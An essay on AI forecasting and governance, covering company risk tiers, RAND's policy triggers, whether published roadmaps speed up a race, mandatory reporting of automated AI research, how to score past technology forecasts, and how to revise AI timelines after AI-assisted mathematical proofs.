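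Other tiers are much less settled. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and has no working tiers for harmful manipulation. Since the code requires estimates only for risks that have tiers, a company can avoid forecasting a risk by not defining tiers for it.

When the estimates stay private, outsiders can't check them against what happened, as OpenAI's cyber tiers illustrate. The third and highest tier is almost word for word the Critical threshold that Astra reached. An estimate from May would show whether the company had expected this a few months ahead. If it had expected the top tier in 2028, the AI Office would have good reason to distrust the company's other estimates.

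Astra also left OpenAI with no higher cyber tier to forecast. The code calls for at least one tier that a model has not yet reached, so the company presumably has to add a fourth tier.

### RAND's triggers

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues is written mainly for US policymakers, who have to plan without knowing which forecast is right. It gives two examples of developments that should trigger a reconsideration of long timelines: AI systems completing multiweek software projects by themselves, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.

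The first trigger may be close. In November 2026 the best systems had a 50% time horizon of about one working week. If "multiweek" means at least two weeks, the time horizon needs to double once more, which at the latest pace would happen around March 2027. But the trigger doesn't specify a success rate, and a planner who wanted 80% reliability on real projects would have to wait considerably longer. The second trigger is also imprecise, since people can disagree about what "substantially automated" means.

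In the same review, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI systems had already passed professional exams, saturated tests meant to last for years, and gained hundreds of millions of users, yet no single capability milestone had changed policy dramatically. Their explanation is that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

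This is consistent, because a trigger for reviewing a plan is a much smaller commitment than a trigger for carrying one out. Officials can agree to meet within a month of an event without knowing what they will decide. But a review is easy to skip. The RAND review doesn't specify who would declare that a trigger had occurred or how soon anyone would have to respond. Without a responsible person and a deadline, a trigger could easily become another milestone that passes without any change in policy.

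The observation about past milestones dates from early 2026, before OpenAI endorsed four California bills on AI safety in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) explained that the company had previously declined to endorse some of these bills but changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities. This shows that a milestone can change a company's position on policy, though such a change does not itself change the law.

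Sarma and colleagues also advise choosing a different kind of evidence for each kind of decision.

| Decision | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety measures | When someone demonstrates the capability | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before it goes on sale |
| Help for displaced workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change | The effects are measurable, and capability alone does not show how many jobs will go |
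| Research funding, training and infrastructure | Continuously | These take years to pay off, and stopping and restarting is costly |

This advice would prevent some common mistakes. A labour ministry would waste a lot of effort if it responded to every new benchmark record, and a security agency would act far too late if it waited for economic statistics. Part of the response to job losses also has to come early, because governments need years to expand unemployment insurance and retraining. A ministry could build these programmes now and wait for the employment figures before spending most of the money.

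The main weakness of this approach is that it relies on having time to watch and respond. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI-level systems arrive in the late 2020s, governments may have to make the most important decisions before the evidence is clear. They recommend that security planners assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be much worse than building testing facilities too early. They also give the opposing argument that premature rules can favour large companies over small ones, discourage useful research, and prevent inventions that nobody can count.

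### Whether a published map speeds up a race

Cremer and Whittlestone worried that a good map of milestones might help developers advance faster. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas examined the related danger that governments might start racing to build AGI once they could see a clear route to it.

Levin and Maas compared AGI with the atomic bomb. Before scientists understood nuclear fission, no amount of money could have produced a bomb, because nobody would have known what to spend it on. Once the remaining problems were mostly engineering, a large state programme could shorten the work by years. Levin and Maas argued that AI research might enter a similar phase, which they called a "runway". A government that believed this had happened might suddenly stop sharing research and cooperating with other countries. They therefore proposed research into how close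 the field was to having a roadmap to AGI.

If that research showed convincingly that the runway had begun, it could itself start the race. Keeping the finding secret might not help, because rivals could infer it from the silence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

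The argument is weaker for AI than for the bomb because AI has already attracted heavy investment even though nobody has a complete roadmap to AGI. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or very roughly $30 billion in today's money. Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Companies evidently think that training larger models with better methods is promising enough to justify the expense, so a public list of milestones would probably add little to the race.

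The risk depends on what people publish. A training method that makes research twice as efficient would help any rival who read about it. A statement that AI leads a quarter of a company's research would not show rivals how to do the same, though it might persuade them to try harder. A government's target can also motivate rivals without helping them build anything. In its 2021 final report, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence cited China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 as a reason for the United States to invest more.

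Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that forecasts influence the events they predict. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, and pessimistic ones can make people complacent. Forecasts can also help safety researchers and regulators prepare, so withholding them has drawbacks. If only a few companies know how quickly AI is automating research, schools, hospitals and legislatures cannot prepare for the consequences as those companies can.

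Secrecy can also intensify a race. Suppose two companies are each doing research 1.5 times as fast as before, but each believes the other is going three times as fast. Both may cut corners on safety to catch up with a lead that doesn't exist, and publishing the real figures could calm them. But if one company really had reached three times, publishing the figures would confirm its rival's fears, so openness reduces racing only when the truth is less alarming than what people already believe.

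### Making companies report their progress

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes that US law require developers to track how far AI has automated its own development, which the company calls progress toward *recursive self-improvement*. Developers would publicly report how they track this progress, with redactions to protect security and trade secrets. They would also share their measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Assessors certified by the center would periodically check those measurements, using methods the center develops.

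OpenAI argues that a lack of shared measurements could increase competitive pressure and make it harder to tell when more safeguards are needed. When it said in September that it had built an automated research intern, OpenAI repeated that it and other companies should be required to track their progress publicly. It said it would keep publishing figures even without a law.

Sarma and colleagues point out that when disclosure is voluntary, a company that reports alone gives information to its rivals and invites attention from regulators. A legal requirement for every leading developer to report would remove that disadvantage.

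But OpenAI measures how long its agents run and Anthropic estimates how much of the work Claude leads, so their current figures don't show which company has automated more. A law would have to specify common measures, such as how much a company's newest model speeds up a fixed research task compared with an older model. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies also record the number and length of experiments that agents run, their error rates and the kinds of problem that researchers give them. Companies could keep the data private at first, but record it in a standard format so that they could later share it securely with regulators.

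The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, objects that OpenAI's blueprint presents obligations as a list when they depend on earlier steps that OpenAI doesn't state. For instance, assessors can't check a company's measurements until the center has developed methods and certified the assessors, which takes staff and money. OpenAI does recommend building up the center first and adding duties gradually, but it gives no dates. A policy like this could use its own roadmap, with arrows from each step to the steps it makes possible.

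OpenAI also stands to benefit, because its blueprint would replace the several state laws it now has to follow on the same risks with a single federal one. The center could test the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but it could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Redactions could matter most, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment showed. A reporting law would need to let someone other than the company decide what has to stay secret.

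As a reasonable compromise, companies could publish their results and keep their methods confidential. The public could learn that AI had doubled the pace of a company's research without learning how, and assessors could examine the confidential details. Companies could also publish sensitive figures six months late, although AI could change a lot in that time at the current pace.

Reporting will do little unless someone is ready to act on it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarises 23 "low-regret" proposals by the think tank IFP that would give governments more options as AI research becomes automated. Governments could, for example, move computing power and skilled people from building more capable models to applying existing ones, or fund research that makes further automation safer. Lehane went further in September, calling for shared rules on when AI development should slow down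 or stop. Neither Lehane's article nor OpenAI's blueprint specifies what level of automation should trigger a slowdown or stop.

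## Scoring past roadmaps and revising current ones

Before officials rely on an AI company's forecasts, they should find out how accurate similar forecasts have been. Sarma and colleagues warn that too few AGI predictions have been resolved to show whose probabilities deserve trust. But many narrower predictions about AI can now be checked, and researchers have been grading forecasts of other technologies for much longer.

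### How to score a roadmap

The simplest score is the share of milestones that arrived on time. It is easy to understand, but it treats a milestone that came a month late the same as one that never came. A forecaster can also get a perfect score by predicting only things that are nearly certain.

Measuring the error in years gives more detail. The error is the actual year minus the forecast year, so +3 means the event came three years later than forecast, and −3 means it came three years earlier. Averaging the errors for only the milestones that have arrived can be misleading. Suppose a 2016 roadmap forecast five milestones for 2022. Two arrived in 2019, and the other three still haven't arrived at the end of 2026. The average error for the two that arrived is −3 years, which makes the forecaster look too cautious, although the other three are already at least four years late.

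For probabilities, the usual measure is the *Brier score*:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, so anyone with an average above that would have done better to say 50% throughout.

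The Brier score also rewards honest forecasts. If an event's true chance is *q*, a forecaster who says *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse. But one score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event with a 10% chance still happens one time in ten. Scorers need many forecasts, preferably about events that do not all depend on the same cause.

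Long deadlines also make early scores favor optimists, because a forecast that something will happen by 2040 can come true in 2026 but can't fail until 2041. If an optimist gives 90% to ten such milestones and one happens early, their only score so far is an excellent Brier score of 0.01. Early scores are fairer if forecasters also give probabilities for nearer dates.

Scorers also have to count milestones that were dropped or are too vague to judge. Suppose a roadmap had 20 milestones, of which 6 arrived on time, 4 did not, 5 were too vague to judge and 5 disappeared in a revision. Its makers could report a hit rate of 60% by counting only the first ten. It would be fairer to report that 30% clearly succeeded and that the true figure could be as high as 80%. Leaving out the other ten would reward vague writing and let planners improve their record by dropping goals that were going badly.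 For the same reason, the constitution goal that Anthropic retired belongs in the record as partly achieved.

### The record for technology in general

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel grade them. The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications to be right and on time, but fewer than half in every other field.

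Later studies found a similar pattern. In *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins (2013) graded forecasts from many sources. Forecasts about computers and autonomous systems were more accurate than those about other technologies, numerical methods did better than expert opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Kott and Perconti (2018) graded forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They rated overall accuracy as quite high and found that forecasters did much better on technologies for gathering and processing information than on those with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles.

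These studies are encouraging, but their success rates probably overstate how accurate forecasters are. Graders can only score forecasts that are clear enough to judge, and the people who wrote those may have been more careful than average. Panels also differ in how generously they score an innovation that only partly arrived. The finding that forecasts about information technology were more accurate is more convincing, because all three studies reported it. One likely reason is that chips improved steadily for decades, so forecasters could extrapolate the trend.

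### Faster chips that never came

The chip industry's roadmap was much more accurate for some quantities than for others. The 2001 edition set a target of 22 nanometres for the half-pitch of memory chips in 2016, and manufacturers were producing memory at about 18 nanometres that year. Its targets for clock frequency, the number of steps a processor takes each second, were far too high.

Until 2000 the roadmap projected that clock frequency would double with each generation of chips. Smaller transistors would make processors 1.4 times as fast, and dividing the work into shorter steps would contribute another factor of 1.4. The 2001 edition gave three reasons why this could not continue, including the limit to how short a useful step can be. But the 2005 edition still projected that frequency would rise as fast as the transistors improved, at about 17% a year until 2022.

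The 2007 edition of the ITRS cut projected growth in clock speed from 17% to about 8% a year, because a chip that used much more than 200 watts would be too expensive to power and cool. From that edition's 2007 figure of 4.7 gigahertz, growth of 17% a year would have led to about 51 gigahertz in 2022, and growth of 8% to about 15. The fastest desktop processors of 2022 ran at just under 6 gigahertz, and only in short bursts. Intel had already cancelled a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004, about three years before the roadmap reflected a problem that its own contributors were facing at work.

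The roadmap's defenders can reply that these figures were targets. The ITRS of 2001 describes its tables as a challenge to the industry. By that standard, a missed target shows that engineers failed to solve a problem, not necessarily that the forecasters were wrong. It would also be unfair to calculate a Brier score for the roadmap, because it gave no probabilities.

But according to the foreword to the same edition, the document "predicts the main trends in the semiconductor industry" for 15 years. Suppliers and programmers also had to plan around some number, and the roadmap included no figure more realistic than the target. A software company that designed a program for a 15-gigahertz processor would have been badly wrong, even if the figure was meant only as a target. Roadmap makers can avoid this problem by publishing each target with the chance of reaching it. Scorers could then judge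 the ambition and the forecast separately.

### Two government programmes

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started the ten-year Fifth Generation project to build computers that reason with logic. It aimed for a machine that could make 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second, when ordinary workstations managed perhaps 100,000. An early plan also called for translation software with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and about 90% accuracy.

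The researchers built several working parallel computers, so a scorer who looked only at hardware could call the project a partial success. But few customers wanted these computers, because cheaper general-purpose machines were improving so quickly. The project also narrowed its goals over the years and never delivered the translator, a failure that a scorer using its final list of goals would miss. Good machine translation came decades later from programs that learned from huge amounts of text, not from the logic machines that were supposed to make it possible.

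The United States responded with the Strategic Computing programme, which its defence research agency, DARPA, began in 1983. One part was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a large eight-wheeled robot that had to pass a series of scheduled public demonstrations. In May 1985 it followed about a kilometre of road at a slow walking pace. In 1987 it crossed some 600 metres of rough ground at a similar speed.

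In *Strategic Computing* (2002), Roland and Shiman describe how the demonstrations shaped the work. The contractor, Martin Marietta, had to succeed on a fixed day on a particular road, so its engineers concentrated on methods that would work there. University researchers had more ambitious ideas about computer vision, but these were riskier to try just before a demonstration. The vehicle reached early milestones without getting much closer to driving on unfamiliar roads, and DARPA ended the project before the end of the decade.

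The demonstrations still had some value, since engineers had to make cameras, computers and steering work together. A better milestone would have used a road the engineers had not seen, chosen on the morning of the test. AI companies face the same temptation to prepare for a specific test when they know which benchmark will decide whether they have met a goal.

### How forecasts of AI have turned out

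The 2016 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues is best known for its predicted dates for high-level machine intelligence, but it also covered 32 narrower tasks. Ten years later, several of the researchers' predictions for these tasks can be graded. The table gives the median date by which they expected a 50% chance that AI could do each task, with task descriptions slightly simplified.

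| Task | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | A program beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not reached by then |
| Write clear Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Reached around 2021 |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2024 | Arguably reached by 2023 |
| Write a history essay that gets a high grade at school | 2026 | Reached by about 2023 |
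| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Reached in 2025 |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Partly reached in 2026 |

The researchers did fairly well on tasks that they expected within ten years, apart from laundry. Their worst errors were in mathematics, where their forecast for the Putnam competition was about 25 years too late. Their forecast for the last task could turn out to be even further off. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and a mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that they would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". But people chose this problem, and the survey also requires AI to choose the theorems itself and to produce such proofs routinely.

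Individual forecasts varied widely around these medians. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022) reports the spread of answers to one version of the 2016 questions. Fourteen people answered the laundry question, and their estimates of when the chance would reach 50% ranged from one year to 100 years away. The middle half of the answers ran from three years to about nine. With so few answers for each task, sampling could explain an error of a year or two in the median, but it is unlikely to explain an error of 25 years.

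Forecasts of benchmark scores have also tended to be too low. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores a year ahead, and *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the results. On MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, the forecasters expected 12.7% and the best system scored 50.3%. On a broad test of academic knowledge, they expected 57.1% and the best system scored 67.5%. But progress in making image recognition resist deliberate manipulation, the closest of his questions to a safety milestone, was slower than they expected.

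In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median expert gave 8.6%. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that former medallists, not the Olympiad, graded its proofs. Google DeepMind's system got the same score, so the milestone does not depend on OpenAI's graders.

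The forecasts score 0.95 and 0.84, which are both very poor. On four AI questions in the tournament, including this one, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of only about 10%, and experts gave them 25%. Bad luck is therefore a less likely explanation, though the four results are related.

The best-publicised predictions have often erred in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The other four, including radiologists becoming obsolete by 2021 and AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, were too optimistic about how soon AI would replace or outperform people. The site deliberately selects the most publicised claims, so its 20% hit rate does not show how accurate forecasts are in general.

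One of its misses also shows why the error in years is worth recording. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. His company, Anthropic, says it passed that level in September 2026, but most companies probably have not. The prediction was roughly a year too early for Anthropic, and nobody can yet calculate the error for all software.

Recent forecasters have tended to predict dates that were too late for tasks whose answers a person or program can check, such as mathematics, coding and exams, and too early for robots, reliability and employers' dependence on AI. A planner could reasonably choose an earlier date for a mathematical milestone than an expert survey gives, but shouldn't apply the same correction to household robots.

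### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. People had solved only one of them when the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance of this happening by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

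The experts disagreed widely about 2040. According to Murphy and colleagues, a quarter gave at least 81% and another quarter gave at most about 30%. The optimists pointed to AI's competition results and to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his team was close to solving one of the problems. Sceptics argued that Olympiad questions can be solved with known methods, while these problems needed deep new ideas.

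AI produced two major results within 15 months. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. They showed that a smooth outside force can make a flow "blow up", meaning some quantity becomes infinite. This answers some of the official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, but not the versions without an outside force, which are what most people mean by the name.

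On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 with important consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians checked it with several programs the next day.

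Most people would say the answer to the panel's question is now "yes", but the written rules require credible reports from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. If people found it with AI's help, a majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute said that the Navier–Stokes problem "has apparently been settled", which could be enough. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) was more guarded about the Riemann hypothesis. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute said that a computer check alone does not satisfy the prize rules and that mathematicians also have to understand and broadly accept the proof.

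The condition about AI's role could also be disputed. Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it, and Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that Masullo considers it far from ready. If the draft is correct, someone could object that people were about to solve the problem anyway. The better reading is that the panel should judge Claude's proof on its own, but the question does not specify this.

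Some forecasters read the rules more strictly from the start. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he counted a problem as solved only once the institute awarding the prize had accepted the solution under its rules, which require at least two years to pass after publication. He therefore gave a probability of only 2% for the end of 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Several panel members also noticed this rule.

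On the looser reading, Mayland's 2% for 2027 scores 0.96 and the median expert's 10% scores 0.81. On the strict reading, nobody can collect a prize for these proofs before late 2028, so the answer for 2027 will be "no" and the forecasts will score 0.0004 and 0.01. Whether the forecasts are terrible or excellent therefore depends on one ambiguous requirement. The Forecasting Research Institute could have avoided this by asking separately when someone would find a proof and when it would be recognised.

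isinlor (2020) asked on Metaculus whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem. In late 2025 the community gave this a 38% chance. Because the question was whether AI would solve the problem before people did, a forecaster could have been right about it while expecting the solution in 2033.

### How surprising the result was

The quarter of experts who gave 81% or more by 2040 were closer to the truth than those who gave 30% or less, but they did not necessarily expect a proof by 2026. To estimate what each group's forecast implied for this date, assume that the chance stays the same from year to year. If someone gives probability *P* to an event within *T* months, the implied chance within the first *t* months is

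1 − (1 − *P*)^(*t*/*T*)

The Riemann proof came about 14 months after the survey, and the deadline at the end of 2040 was about 184 months after it. A forecast of 81% therefore implies about a 12% chance by 20 November 2026, and a forecast of 30% implies about 3%. For the Navier–Stokes result, which came two months earlier, the figures are about 10% and 2%, so even the optimists should have been somewhat surprised by both results.

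Many experts probably expected the yearly chance to rise as AI improved. At a constant rate, the median forecast of 60% by 2040 would imply 27% by the end of 2030, but the median expert gave only 20%. Experts may therefore have given lower probabilities for 2026 than the constant-rate formula suggests.

Suppose a planner had trusted the two groups equally. The result was about 4.5 times as likely on the optimists' forecast as on the sceptics' (12.1% ÷ 2.7%), so the planner should now give the optimists' view 4.5 times as much weight, or about 82% to 18%. This is a big change, but the sceptics could still be right, because this part of mathematics may suit AI unusually well.

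After the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Williams. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. These forecasters were sensible and had access to the news, but they still adjusted their expectations too little.

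### Which other milestones should move

The planner's new weights change other forecasts only where the optimists and sceptics disagree. Suppose the optimists give a 60% chance that AI systems will do most AI research by 2032, and the sceptics give 20%. The planner's forecast was 40% with equal weights and is about 53% with the new ones. If the two groups give 30% and 26% chances that a robot will be able to do ordinary housework by then, the same change raises the forecast only from 28% to 29%.

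Here is roughly how far different milestones should move. The entries are judgements rather than calculations.

| Milestone | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other well-defined problems in mathematics | Much earlier | The same methods apply, and a computer can check the answer |
| AI research with a measurable goal, such as faster training | Earlier | Systems can try many ideas and keep those that work |
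| Choosing good research questions | Slightly earlier | People chose the problems that AI solved |
| Robots that do housework | Almost none | A proof does not provide better hands or more practice in homes |
| A Clay prize for an AI-assisted proof | Earlier, but not before late 2028 | The two-year wait doesn't depend on what AI can do |

Other evidence already supports the first row. When the panel answered in 2025, AI systems solved fewer than 10% of problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) puts AI's success rate on well-defined research problems at about 90% by autumn 2026. The median expert had expected AI to reach 75% on the benchmark's three easier tiers by the end of 2030, and it has presumably passed that more than four years early.

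Even so, AI had helped solve only ten of the 49 questions in FrontierMath's separate collection of open problems by the autumn. AI systems solved five alone, and people working with AI solved the other five. The ten included one of the three problems classed as potential breakthroughs but only two of the 18 in the "solid result" category. A planner would be wrong to assume that AI must be able to do everything easier than the Riemann hypothesis, just as a chess champion is not necessarily good at every easier game.

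The second row matters most for safety. Zvi quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Yudkowsky also notes that people named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign before they knew AI could solve it. This makes the proof stronger evidence than earlier successes, which a sceptic could dismiss by saying that the problem had turned out to be easier than it looked.

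Success in mathematics may not carry over to AI research. A proof is either valid or not and costs little to check, while testing a new training method on a large model can cost millions of dollars and give a noisy result. In Epoch AI's October 2026 test, two capable models failed to match a recent training method developed by humans, which suggests that this difference matters. The Riemann result should therefore move forecasts of automated AI research earlier, but by less than forecasts about mathematics.

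Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, shortened his timelines considerably in November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

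The first half of this revision is easier to defend than the second. Much of AI research has goals that a computer can measure, so success in mathematics is relevant evidence. Matching the best surgeon or diplomat requires skills that are much harder to test automatically, and progress there may depend on slow feedback from the real world. Patel could answer that automated researchers would find ways around this. But then the date for every other field depends on the date for AI research and on how much those researchers speed up progress, and mathematical proofs provide little evidence about the latter.

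The researcher Ege Erdil gave later dates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published the same month. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Part of the gap between the two forecasts exists because they are for different events. AI could match the best experts by 2030, while the robots, factories and laws needed for full automation could take another ten years.

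A forecaster with Erdil's dates should probably have raised the 20% somewhat after the Riemann proof, unless that estimate already allowed for such results. The 2040 date doesn't need to change much if it depends mainly on physical work. The two would disagree more usefully about a nearer milestone, such as whether an AI system will invent a training method that leading companies adopt before the end of 2027.

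Forecasters should also avoid counting the same evidence several times. The unit distance result, Navier–Stokes and Riemann all came within six months from the internal models of two companies, which probably use similar training methods. The results support the view that these methods work very well in mathematics, but they are not three separate reasons to expect rapid progress in medicine.

### Revising after a hit, a miss or a bypass

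When a milestone appears to have been reached, planners should first check that the event meets the written rules, then compare its date with the whole forecast rather than just the median. If it came unusually early, they should look at the reasons people gave for expecting it later. For example, an expert who thought AI would need an entirely new design to solve Millennium Prize problems has a much better reason to change other forecasts than one who gave a low chance because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. The second expert has learned nothing new about that rule.

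How planners should respond to a missed milestone depends on why it was missed. For example, a hypothetical milestone might require an AI system to complete at least 40 of 50 month-long software projects before January 2029. If the best system completes 38, the planners could push the later milestones back by a few months. If it completes five, they were probably wrong about how closely test tasks resemble real projects, and should recalculate every date that relied on that assumption. If no organisation ran the test, the planners have learned nothing about AI, and should arrange a test before changing the forecast.

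People revising a roadmap should ask whether the cause of a delay will affect later steps. A chip shortage would, so adding the same delay to every date may not be enough. A dispute over who pays the testers would delay only the result of that test.

A *bypass* happens when AI reaches a later milestone without passing through a supposedly necessary earlier one. For example, the 2019 community roadmap placed building a store of about a billion facts before later milestones that language models reached without it. Planners should then keep the later milestone but delete the arrow leading to it from the skipped one. They should also check other arrows that rest on the same reasoning, because an expert who was wrong about one necessary step was quite likely wrong about similar ones. The skipped milestone should stay in the record as bypassed, since marking it as a hit would make the roadmap look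 more accurate than it was.

The Riemann proof may turn out to have bypassed an earlier milestone. Williams quotes Tao saying in March that mathematicians valued the problem partly because they expected a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between existing fields. A roadmap might reasonably have put "AI invents an important new mathematical theory" before "AI proves the Riemann hypothesis". The proof is so long and rough that mathematicians can't yet tell whether it contains an important new idea. Until they can, planners should leave the earlier milestone open.

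Planners need to revise AI roadmaps often, and the chip industry's two-year cycle would be far too slow for AI at its current pace. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking its panel some earlier questions again, starting with AI's effect on society by 2040. This gives forecasters a regular chance to change their answers and keeps the old ones on record, so nobody can quietly replace a bad forecast.

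A record of revisions can reveal a mistake before any deadline arrives. Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved their dates for AGI earlier over the past five years. Forecasts should change with new evidence, but forecasters should not expect them to rise or fall on average. If a planner thinks next year's news is equally likely to raise a forecast from 40% to 60% or lower it to 30%, the forecast should already be 45%. Similarly, a panel that has moved its dates earlier several years in a row, and expects to do so again, should move them earlier now.
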